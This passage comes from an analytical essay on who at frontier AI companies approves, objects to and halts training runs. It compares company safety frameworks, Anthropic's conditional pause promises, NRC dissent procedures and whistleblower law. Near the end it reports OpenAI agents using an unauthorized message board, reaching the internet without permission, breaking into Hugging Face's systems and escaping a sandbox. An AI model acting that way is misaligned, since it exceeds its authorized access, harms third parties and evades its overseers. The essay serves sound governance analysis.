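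| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | The board and internal auditors | Nobody named |
| Amazon | The testing team | Senior leadership | A company-wide governance program | Nobody named |
| xAI | An "owner" for each type of risk | Nobody named | Not specified | Nobody named |

### Two signatures at Anthropic

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy. After deciding, they promptly send the report, their decision and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The May 2025 version required them to inform both bodies before going ahead.

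Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The officer approves relevant decisions on development and deployment, checks major contracts against the policy, and receives reports of possible violations. The officer also interprets the policy and, with the chief executive, proposes changes to it. This gives one insider a lot of power. In October 2024 the job passed from one co-founder, Sam McCandlish, to another, Jared Kaplan.

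If approval requires both signatures, each signer has a veto. But the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them, so it is unclear whether the officer could in practice stop a run that the chief executive wanted.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic. The company set it up in 2023 and gave it the power to elect a majority of the board. According to Anthropic's policy updates page (2026), the trustees gained further powers in April. They can now demand an external review of a Risk Report, they must approve the choice of reviewer, and the company must brief them regularly. They also comment publicly at the end of the Public Benefit Report, which Anthropic (2026) plans to issue every year.

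The trustees have the most power under the policy when the marginal-risk argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, because the board and the Trust must then both approve the Risk Report. This rule is sensible, since that argument is the easiest for an eager executive to abuse. But the policy doesn't specify who decides whether the argument plays a "major" role. If the chief executive and the officer decide that themselves, they also decide whether they need anyone else's approval, just as the missile program manager could avoid needing a superior's signature by getting a hazard rated as less likely.

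None of this has to happen before a training run, and Risk Reports must cover an unreleased model only if it poses significantly greater risks than any Anthropic has already analyzed. The company can use a model internally between reports and then explain in the next one whether the decision still looks reasonable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the review before internal deployment. That review happens before release but after the model has been trained.

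### One decider at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or someone they designate makes the final decision on whether to deploy a model and accepts the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The group makes the final decision only on narrower matters, such as whether the framework covers a particular model when this is unclear.

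The group depends heavily on the people it advises. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has the final say on the group's decisions. Leaders may also decide without the group, so it cannot "filibuster" a decision by never finishing its advice. But this also lets a chief executive in a hurry skip the advice. At NASA, by contrast, the relevant technical authority must formally concur when a safety risk remains.

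*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute in August over the staff who do the underlying work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI replied that the team still existed. Either way, an advisory group can't give much independent advice if the leaders it advises control both its membership and the evidence it receives.

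The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments that kept the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation in charge of safety and security. Delaware's attorney general said the committee has the authority to halt a model's release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, argues that the commitments also cover decisions such as how to test an unreleased model and how soon to resume training after an incident. If so, the nonprofit is responsible for training decisions that its board doesn't have to approve in advance.

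The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversees severe risks for the purposes of European law, under the *Frontier Governance Framework* that OpenAI issued in May 2026. Korbak and colleagues included a Mission Advisory Council when they wrote to the bodies they considered responsible for safety, but neither framework lists it among the decision-makers.

OpenAI's rules on training are much less detailed than its rules on deployment. The May document says a model whose remaining risk is acceptable "may be approved for continued development", but it refers readers to the 2025 framework for who decides, and that framework mostly discusses deployment. The framework does require safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level, though OpenAI wrote in it that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*,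 the company designated Astra as its first Critical model on September 1, 2026, two weeks after announcing the rewrite. It was still relying on the 2025 framework at the time.

The leaders' vetoes in the guidelines OpenAI published later that month fill part of the gap, but they apply to reinforcement learning, not pretraining. It is also unclear how the vetoes fit with the older framework, which gives all final decisions to the chief executive. If the chief executive can overrule them, they amount to strong advice.

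One of the vetoes belongs to the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who is also responsible for producing better models. He said in August that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because the company had underestimated what it could do. This shows the limits of his veto, since a leader who underestimates a model will see no reason to stop its training.

### The other companies

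Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, from February 2025, sets out a procedure for releasing a model but has no similar procedure for starting a training run. If a model crosses a dangerous threshold, the testing team reports this to the senior vice president in charge of building the model, the chief security officer and a company lawyer. Senior leaders must approve the precautions before deployment, and they review the safety results as part of a go/no-go decision.

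Microsoft's policy, from the same month, gives the release decision to executives responsible for AI governance or their delegates. The company also promises to pause development if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce. Meta's February 2025 policy similarly calls for stopping development of a model that reaches its highest risk level. Both rules apply to training, so on paper they are stronger than a rule that covers only release. But neither company named a person who must order the stop, so an employee who thought development should stop couldn't tell from the policy who should decide.

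Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework requires a governance body to find the safety case adequate before release, and in some cases before large-scale internal use. An earlier version gave examples of such bodies, including the company's AGI Safety Council. A council can bring together more expertise than one executive, but the framework doesn't specify how such a body votes or whether a single member can block a model. xAI's August 2025 policy assigns each type of risk an owner who is responsible for reducing it, but that responsibility doesn't necessarily include the authority to refuse a release.

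Public rules are even harder to find in China. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments through an industry association. They promised to set up safety teams and test their models, but did not say who would approve a training run. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a much more detailed framework in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a consultancy. The laboratory offered it as a voluntary model for other developers.

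### Twelve frameworks compared

Many AI companies do not name who decides. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the policies of twelve companies, none of them Chinese, on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

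An assessment of twelve AI companies found that most use phrases such as "may consider" about serious steps like pausing development, and that it is unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto. Only Anthropic had anything like an executive risk officer, and seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51 percent overall and 75 percent on governance. The median governance score was only 20 percent, so governance is where the typical company falls furthest short of what its peers already do. Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while methods for analyzing AI risk are still new. That seems right, since a company can decide right away who has to sign for a training run, but nobody knows how to measure a model's hidden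 aims reliably.

The scores have limits. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which had helped write the framework they used as their standard. They scored whether a policy contained a commitment, and did not check how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it. A company with a badly written policy could still be careful in practice. The study also came out before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and OpenAI's training guidelines, so neither company's score describes its present rules.

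A California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, though it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A company can't violate a rule about who approves a training run if its framework doesn't include one, so a precise policy exposes it to more legal risk than a vague one.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause became conditional

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, except in an extreme emergency in which a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 the company added a broader exception in a footnote, under which it might lower its own requirements if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards.

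The promise was therefore conditional well before 2026, but the default was to stop. Anthropic could have continued without the required safeguards only if it could point to a dangerous rival.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but it acknowledged that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the entire industry should do. The company no longer promised to follow the industry-wide recommendations if its competitors did not.

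Two commitments to delay remain. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or that have doubled the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
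- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind, it will delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic does not commit to delay if even one such competitor is careless, or if Anthropic can't tell how close or how careful its competitors are. If it is 70 percent confident that nobody else is near, that is probably not "clear evidence", so the first commitment doesn't apply, even though Anthropic probably has time to stop. Anthropic concedes that it often won't know which situation it is in.

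The rewrite reversed the burden of proof. Under the old policy, uncertainty about competitors was a reason to pause, because Anthropic needed evidence to use an exception. Now it is obliged to pause only if it has evidence. Engineers faced a similar reversal the night before the Challenger launch, when they had to prove that the boosters would fail.

In April, Anthropic clarified that it may still pause in any circumstances, and that it would strongly consider pausing even where the policy doesn't require it. It paused training for several weeks in 2026. Defenders can fairly say that a company willing to stop when it sees a problem is safer than one that follows a rigid rule without conviction. But a voluntary pause depends on who is in charge at the time, and the promise made in advance was meant to bind people who might later be under pressure.

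### The argument from competition

Anthropic made the change, and considers marginal risk, because less careful developers would set the pace if it stopped alone. Economists call this a collective action problem, because each company would accept a limit that bound everyone but would lose by accepting it alone.

This is a serious argument, but every competitor can make it. Stelling and colleagues warn that when several companies measure their risks against one another, all their standards could weaken. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this by requiring the company to admit when the absolute risk is high, explain how it compared itself with its competitors, and report what it did to seek regulation.

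OpenAI has a narrower version of the same exception. It may relax a safeguard only after rigorously confirming that another developer has released or built a dangerous model without comparable protection. It must acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and judge that the overall risk won't meaningfully increase. Evidence about a particular rival is a better basis for the decision than a general worry about the race. But having stronger safeguards than a rival with almost none isn't hard, and OpenAI's framework, unlike Anthropic's, doesn't require the board to approve the change.

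Critics can also point out that Anthropic acted early, since it wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the promise and relied on the 2024 exception if that situation ever arose. Separately, Chris Painter of METR told Time magazine when the new policy came out that, without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually and never reach a point that sets off an alarm.

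Being more careful than the competition may not be enough, either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits the company with costly decisions and a relatively strong safety culture, but thinks even the best available developer can be inadequate to the problem. Anthropic's defenders can accept this, because they claim only that the world would be worse off if Anthropic dropped out.

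That claim is hard to test. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused frontier training in 2026 and remained among the leading developers, so a company can clearly stay competitive after a pause of a few weeks, though it might not after a pause of a year. Competition is therefore a weak reason to refuse a short delay, which may be all that a failed safety case requires, and a stronger reason to refuse an indefinite one.

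Anthropic's chief executive wants the law to solve the problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation and described steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily. He also argued that the risks depend heavily on AI developers' choices, including whether they are willing or required to hold back a model when something looks wrong. A law that bound every developer would remove most of the reason for a conditional promise. Until such a law exists, his argument about developers' choices also applies to Anthropic.

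### Deciders who own part of the company

Anthropic bars its external reviewers from having a financial interest in the company but has no such rule for the people who make the decision. When Kaplan took over as Responsible Scaling Officer, he and the chief executive were both co-founders.

An executive who owns shares can expect to gain from a training run that is bad for society, because the executive can lose no more than the value of the shares, while most of the damage falls on other people. Suppose a company is worth $500 billion, and a new training run has a 99 percent chance of adding $20 billion to its value and a 1 percent chance of bankrupting it and causing $5 trillion of damage to the public. The expected damage is $50 billion, far more than the expected gain, so the run is bad for society. But an executive who owns 1 percent of the shares has a 99 percent chance of gaining $200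 million and a 1 percent chance of losing $5 billion, which is an average gain of about $148 million.

Real executives also care about their families, their reputations and the rest of the world, and several founders started their companies partly because they worried about AI. The example shows only the direction of the financial incentive. Executives who own no shares still face a conflict of interest. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no equity in the company, but he still had investors to satisfy and rivals to beat. Safety measures also use resources that researchers want. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power a run needs.

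The most direct way for a board to reduce the conflict is to require its own approval for the riskiest runs. Anthropic already requires board approval for Risk Reports that rely on marginal risk. Directors would need technical staff who report to them, or they would have to rely on a summary by the people who want the run. The directors would also have to meet quickly, or a decision meant to take days could delay a run for weeks.

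The board could also protect the person who advises against a run. Under rules the Federal Reserve adopted in 2014, a large American bank's chief risk officer reports to a risk committee of the board as well as to the chief executive. An AI company could do the same, and let the committee set the officer's pay and approve any dismissal. The company could also stop tying executives' bonuses to release dates and make them wait several years before selling shares, so that an accident would cost them money.

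Delaware law, which governs many American companies, gives directors a reason to take some of these steps. In 2019 the state's supreme court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board appeared to have had no system for overseeing food safety. The ruling requires boards to try to monitor the central dangers of their business, but not to make good decisions about them.

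Founders can make all this difficult. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so its directors can't easily defy him and keep their seats. At Anthropic, the Trust offers some protection because its trustees, who own no shares in the company, choose most of the board. But Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

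Even a board with full legal authority may be unable to use it. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees, many of whom had expected to sell shares at a high price, threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. Directors who want to be able to stop a training run would do better with a smaller power that they use routinely, such as withholding computing time until the safety case is good enough.

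## How dissent is raised, answered and protected

A board can stop a dangerous training run only if it knows about the danger, and the first people to notice are often engineers several levels below. A dissent channel is a procedure for raising a disagreement and getting an answer from someone with authority. NASA strengthened its dissent channel after losing the space shuttle Columbia. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has particularly detailed rules and has surveyed the people who used them. AI companies mostly offer narrower channels, for reporting that somebody has broken a rule.

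### Two ways to object at the NRC

NRC employees object in different ways before and after the agency takes a position. While a document is still a draft, anyone helping to write or review it can file a non-concurrence, a formal statement of disagreement. The NRC says the purpose is to ensure that it hears, understands and considers the objection before it decides.

Once the agency has adopted a position, employees and contractors can file a differing professional opinion. A directive from the NRC (2023) sets out the steps:

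1. The objector describes the disputed position, what is wrong with it, what could happen if the agency keeps it, and what the agency could do instead. Normally the objector must have discussed the matter with managers first.
2. A program manager checks within 10 business days whether the objection qualifies, and may spend another 10 trying to broker an agreement.
3. A panel, usually of three people, takes the case. The objector can suggest names, and one of them normally gets a seat. The chair is a senior official, usually from another office, and cannot be the objector's boss or the boss's boss.
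4. The panel agrees with the objector on a written summary of the dispute, which makes it harder to answer a weaker objection than the real one. It then has 75 business days from its creation to investigate and report.
5. A senior manager decides within 30 business days and explains the decision in writing. The manager is free to reject the panel's advice.
6. An employee who is still dissatisfied has 15 business days to appeal, usually to the executive director for operations, who runs the staff. Contractors cannot appeal.

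The manager in the fifth step normally heads the office that issued the disputed document, so the first decision comes from someone with a reason to defend that document. But the objector should also receive the panel's report, so a manager who rejects the report has to give reasons to someone who knows what it found.

The NRC does not accept anonymous opinions under this process, but a manager can file one for somebody who wants to stay unnamed. When the case closes, the objector can ask for the file to be made public, and managers decide how much to release. The NRC (2014) compared itself with other agencies that had similar processes and found that it was the only one to publish summaries of its decisions. Some objections still stay private. In a paper asking the commissioners to approve changes to reactor inspections, NRC staff disclosed that a colleague had filed a non-concurrence, but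 put the document and the reply to it in a non-public enclosure that the commissioners could read.

The time limits for a differing professional opinion at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used to total 135 business days, or about six months, with up to 77 more for an appeal. A training run could easily finish in that time. In March 2026 the agency cut its target to between 11 and 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Non-concurrences, which had been taking 59 business days, should now take 11 to 15. Staff assigned to a case will work on nothing else until they finish it, and a new screening tool ranks each objection by its importance to safety so that minor ones get less attention.

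Two trials of the new non-concurrence process took an average of 7.5 business days. That is fast enough to be useful during a training run, but two is a very small sample, and neither case was a differing professional opinion. Objections also have to be ranked before anyone has studied them closely, so an engineer with a serious but poorly explained worry could get the short review.

### How often objections succeed

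Mike King, the executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that staff use the two processes about 10 times a year or less, although the agency makes thousands of decisions. The NRC does not seem to publish how often an objection changes a decision.

The NRC may not judge the two processes mainly by whether they change decisions. In an internal NRC review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, Harrison (2018) found wide agreement among his interviewees that the agency would keep both processes even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal hearing. He also warned against judging the processes by the number of objections, because a fall could mean that people are settling their differences informally or that they are afraid to file.

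Harrison is right about the count, but staff would soon stop using a hearing that never changed anything. By his own account, dissent improves a decision only if someone with a sound objection chooses to raise it and the review reaches the right answer. Figures on outcomes would not prove that the answers were right, but staff could at least see from them whether anyone had ever won.

A published file can be useful even when the objector loses. In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed an opinion arguing that the plant should not run until its owner had shown that key equipment could survive earthquakes on nearby faults. The agency rejected his argument in 2014 and again on appeal. It then released the file, so engineers outside the agency could compare his reasoning with the reply.

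### What happened to the objectors

The NRC forbids retaliation against people who use these processes. In practice, many of them have reported it. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) gave results from a survey that the agency had carried out the year before among staff who had filed formal objections:

| Reported experience | Share |
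|---|---|
| Poor performance reviews afterward | About 75% |
| Exclusion from work activities | 63% |
| Being passed over for promotion | 25% |
| Verbal abuse by supervisors or colleagues | 25% |
| Full consideration of their views before the decision | 32% |

A second survey, in 2014, was much more favorable. The NRC asked the 12 people who had filed differing professional opinions and still worked there, and nine replied. All nine felt management had heard them, and eight thought their panel had been knowledgeable, independent and thorough. However, the survey left out everyone who had quit, and those with the worst experiences were probably the most likely to leave. Both surveys must also have been small, since so few people file.

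The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC’s Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000) noted that reviews in 1987, 1989 and 1994 had already found a fear of reprisal. In 2018 the agency released a study by Renee Pedersen, who had managed both processes for years. Lochbaum (2018) wrote in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* that everyone who answered a 2016 survey on the subject had reported some negative consequence. Lochbaum worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticizes the agency.

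These are people's own accounts, and a poor performance review may sometimes have been deserved. The directive allows managers to pursue an "unrelated personnel action" against someone who has objected, and outsiders can find it very hard to tell whether an action is unrelated. But colleagues deciding whether to speak up will act on what they believe happened. Suppose ten engineers notice the same flaw in a training run, and each independently has a 30 percent chance of objecting. The chance that at least one objects is 97 percent. If fear cuts each engineer's chance to 5 percent, the chance of at least one objection falls to 40 percent.

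Harrison gathered more than 400 complaints and concerns about the two processes. Among other things, he recommended an ombudsman, a neutral official who helps the two sides settle a dispute informally. NASA, the Food and Drug Administration and the drug company Pfizer had one.

### Reporting channels at AI companies

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff can report possible violations of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose who receives the report. One option is the Responsible Scaling Officer, and another must be an executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

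Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly, keep a record and protect the person who made the report from retaliation. Every quarter it tells the board about the reports it has received, including those it could not substantiate. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly and may also tell the public.

To object to a decision, people need to know what the decision-makers knew. Anthropic shares its complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and gives all staff with regular clearance a version with minimal redactions. An employee who has read the full report can notice if the public version leaves out something important.

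OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, and it runs a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. Its 2025 *Preparedness Framework* invites any employee to raise concerns about possible violations of the framework or how the company carries it out. Employees may also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, although the company can withhold very sensitive details. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of the seven companies it assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy.

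Google DeepMind's September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* does not seem to include a reporting procedure. DeepMind staff can use Google's general channels, and Google's code of conduct forbids retaliation against people who report a possible violation. Those channels handle all kinds of misconduct, from bribery to harassment, so the person who receives a report may know little about training AI models.

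### A broken rule and a bad judgment

Anthropic employees can report violations of its policy, but an employee's disagreement with a risk estimate doesn't establish a violation. If the company went seven months without publishing a Risk Report, a month longer than the policy allows, an employee could report it and anyone could confirm it from the publication dates. But if the report came out on time and an employee thought it put the chance of sabotage by a model ten times too low, nobody would have broken the policy, which leaves that judgment to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. An investigator looking for a violation could close the case even if the employee was right.

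The most important disagreements about a training run are likely to be about judgment rather than misconduct. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch, for example, thought that managers were about to make a terrible decision that the managers were entitled to make.

Anthropic partly provides for this, because staff criticism of a draft Risk Report goes to the decision-makers and then the board. That is a good way to bring them an objection, but the policy gives the critic no right to a reply or an appeal, and it does not require a Risk Report before a training run.

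OpenAI's wording covers slightly more than reports of violations, because a concern about how the company carries out its framework could be about a bad judgment. The dissent report in its September 2026 training guidelines goes further, but it gives only one appointed critic a formal way to object. Another engineer who thinks the critic has missed the real danger does not seem to have a right to file a second report.

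None of the three companies has published a procedure like the NRC's, in which any employee can dispute a judgment and receive written reasons from somebody with the power to change it. The NRC has about 10 cases a year, which suggests that such a right would not overwhelm managers with objections, though fear may keep some employees from objecting. A company could also limit the right to objections about severe harm and require an answer within days. While an objection is pending, a sensible default would be to pause the run if the objector has identified a specific claim in the safety case that may be false, and otherwise to continue.

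### Staff who went public

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize it and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, refused to sign, even though he believed refusing would cost him most of his family's wealth. Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's shares and was embarrassed. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares back, and it released former employees from the agreements.

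The next month, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help them much, because those laws focus on illegal conduct and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They asked companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks
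- set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organization
- let staff discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not retaliate against people who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.

Companies have accepted the first request more readily than the last. Anthropic now promises that no agreement with its staff will stop them from raising safety concerns publicly or from revealing that a non-disparagement clause exists. But companies can discourage criticism without banning it. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of very advanced AI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for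 comment.

### The October 2026 dismissals

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. They were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). The three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, then published their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies.

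ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives both accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals were "not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not disclose what the researchers had shared.

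Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, and according to the letter he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

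Both sides could be partly right. A researcher can break a rule about information while trying to make a model safer, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who annoy it. The public evidence does not show which happened. OpenAI has good reasons not to publish the material, but it could explain which rule it believes the researchers broke, or ask an independent reviewer to assess the evidence and publish a conclusion.

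The uncertainty is a problem for safety. The researchers feared that the way OpenAI had talked about their dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly. Employees who work with outside evaluators cannot learn from this case what is forbidden, so their safest choice is to tell the evaluators less, even though OpenAI depends on those evaluators for independent evidence about its training runs.

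Other staff have taken their worries to reporters. Axios reported on November 24 that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. The companies' own channels are weakest at handling disagreements about judgment like these. Press coverage can alert the public to such disagreements, but it doesn't provide each objector with a reasoned answer.

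### What the law protects

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, protects some employees who give a warning. A developer may not punish them for it, or use a contract to prevent it, if they have reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

- The developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. That means, roughly, a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
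- The developer has violated SB 53, which includes failing to follow its own published safety framework.

Developers with revenue above $500 million a year must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update the person who made a report monthly and their officers and directors at least quarterly. If a case goes to court, the employee must show that the warning contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons without the warning. This demanding standard helps employees whose employers point to some other fault to justify the punishment.

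The protection has large gaps. It excludes contractors and covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may leave out an engineer who happens to find a flaw in a sandbox. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer when reporting suspected lawbreaking, but not necessarily when warning about a danger that breaks no law.

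To be protected by SB 53, a warning must also go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Warnings to journalists, the public or organizations such as METR are not covered, so an employee who gave METR confidential evidence without permission could not rely on the law, however serious the danger.

The third gap affects employees who think a run is too risky even though the company's framework permits it. Reporting a violation of the framework is fairly safe, but a vague framework is hard to violate. Without a violation, an employee has to meet the higher test of a specific and substantial danger. Suppose an engineer puts the chance of a catastrophic escape at 1 in 200, mostly because the tests were poor. Many people would want to hear that warning, but it is unclear whether a court would call the danger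 specific.

European law is broader in one respect. Since August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower rules have covered reports of violations of its AI Act. They protect contractors as well as employees, and can protect someone who goes public after the authorities fail to act or when the danger to the public is imminent. But these rules too concern breaches of the law, so they would not clearly cover an employee who thinks a lawful training run is a mistake.

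### Secrecy and the need to warn

AI companies have strong reasons to keep some information secret. A description of how a model escaped its sandbox could help another model or a criminal do the same, and details of training methods could help a careless rival catch up. Anthropic's stated reasons for redacting its Risk Reports include legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and personal privacy. If a company's staff leaked freely, people there would also find it harder to write candidly, and its safety cases would get worse.

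However, people inside the company decide whether a warning is justified, even though those who would suffer most from a disastrous run are mostly outside it. If employees can warn only their own managers, outsiders have to trust the judgment those employees are questioning.

A warning usually needs much less detail than an attack does. A regulator who hears "The company is training this model without monitoring its use of tools" knows what to investigate, but a thief would learn very little from it. The NRC's directive allows for objections that contain classified information, and its panels can consult experts from outside the agency. So secrecy is a good reason to control who receives the details of a warning, but not to keep all outsiders from hearing it.

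The recipient must also be able to understand the warning. An attorney general's office has legal power but may have few people who can judge a safety case, while METR has the expertise but no legal power. A company could give its staff a standing right to take safety concerns to a named outside evaluator who is bound to confidentiality. The company would need to write down in advance what staff may share, and name somebody who can quickly answer questions about doubtful cases. Korbak and OpenAI would then both have known the rule, though they might still have disagreed about whether he had followed it.

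## Stopping a run and allowing it to restart

When a model is breaking into another company's computers, somebody has to stop it right away, without the days it can take to give an engineer a reasoned answer to an objection. Somebody later has to decide when the work may resume. OpenAI faced both decisions more than once in 2026 and published dated accounts, so outsiders can follow much of what happened.

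### From the first warning to the October restart

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began RL training of several research models it did not plan to release. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent (a copy of a model working on a task with tools) using an unauthorized message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the next problem did not know about the board or understand its significance.

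On July 4, heavy activity by the agents knocked out an internal software service. Security staff opened an incident the next day, fixed the weakness they knew about and rebuilt the service. OpenAI then restarted its cybersecurity evaluations. By July 8 the agents were exchanging messages again, and by July 11 they were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI began stopping the evaluations on July 19, after a security alert.

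| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did or found |
|---|---|
| Late July onward | Paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra in cybersecurity, and paused Astra work that fell short of stricter security rules |
| August 18 | Disclosed the two-week pause, with its largest planned RL run still on hold |
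| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Rated Astra Critical |
| September 20 | Found that a research model had reached the internet from its sandbox |
| About September 25 | Paused training of its latest models again |
| October 1 | Resumed training |
| October 23 | Disclosed that it had resumed |

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the summer pause as the first time OpenAI had held back any part of AI development over safety concerns. Right after the July incident, OpenAI stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for work that could run code or reach the internet through tools. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided workload by workload what could resume. According to Fortune, smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and customer products continued while the largest run was on hold.

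Astra took no part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI restricted it because the company could not rule out that the model had reached the dangerous level. OpenAI came to this conclusion on the night of August 6 and announced it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Later tests supported the precaution. Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might already have seen the answers, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws.

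The largest run was on hold for at most about 40 days, counting from July 19. OpenAI called the run "planned" in August and "restarted" in September, so it is unclear whether training had begun before the hold. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold after August 28.

吴 (2026) reported for Chinese state television, in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*, that the September pause covered training, evaluation and any tool use by OpenAI's latest generation of models. The pause presumably stopped the large run again, although OpenAI does not seem to have confirmed this. It lasted about six days. KSL reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that both RL training and internal use of the most advanced models had resumed.

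OpenAI hasn't published how much money the pauses cost. It wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it moved staff from other work to security, safety and alignment. The computing power for the new monitoring is a continuing expense.

### Who made the decisions

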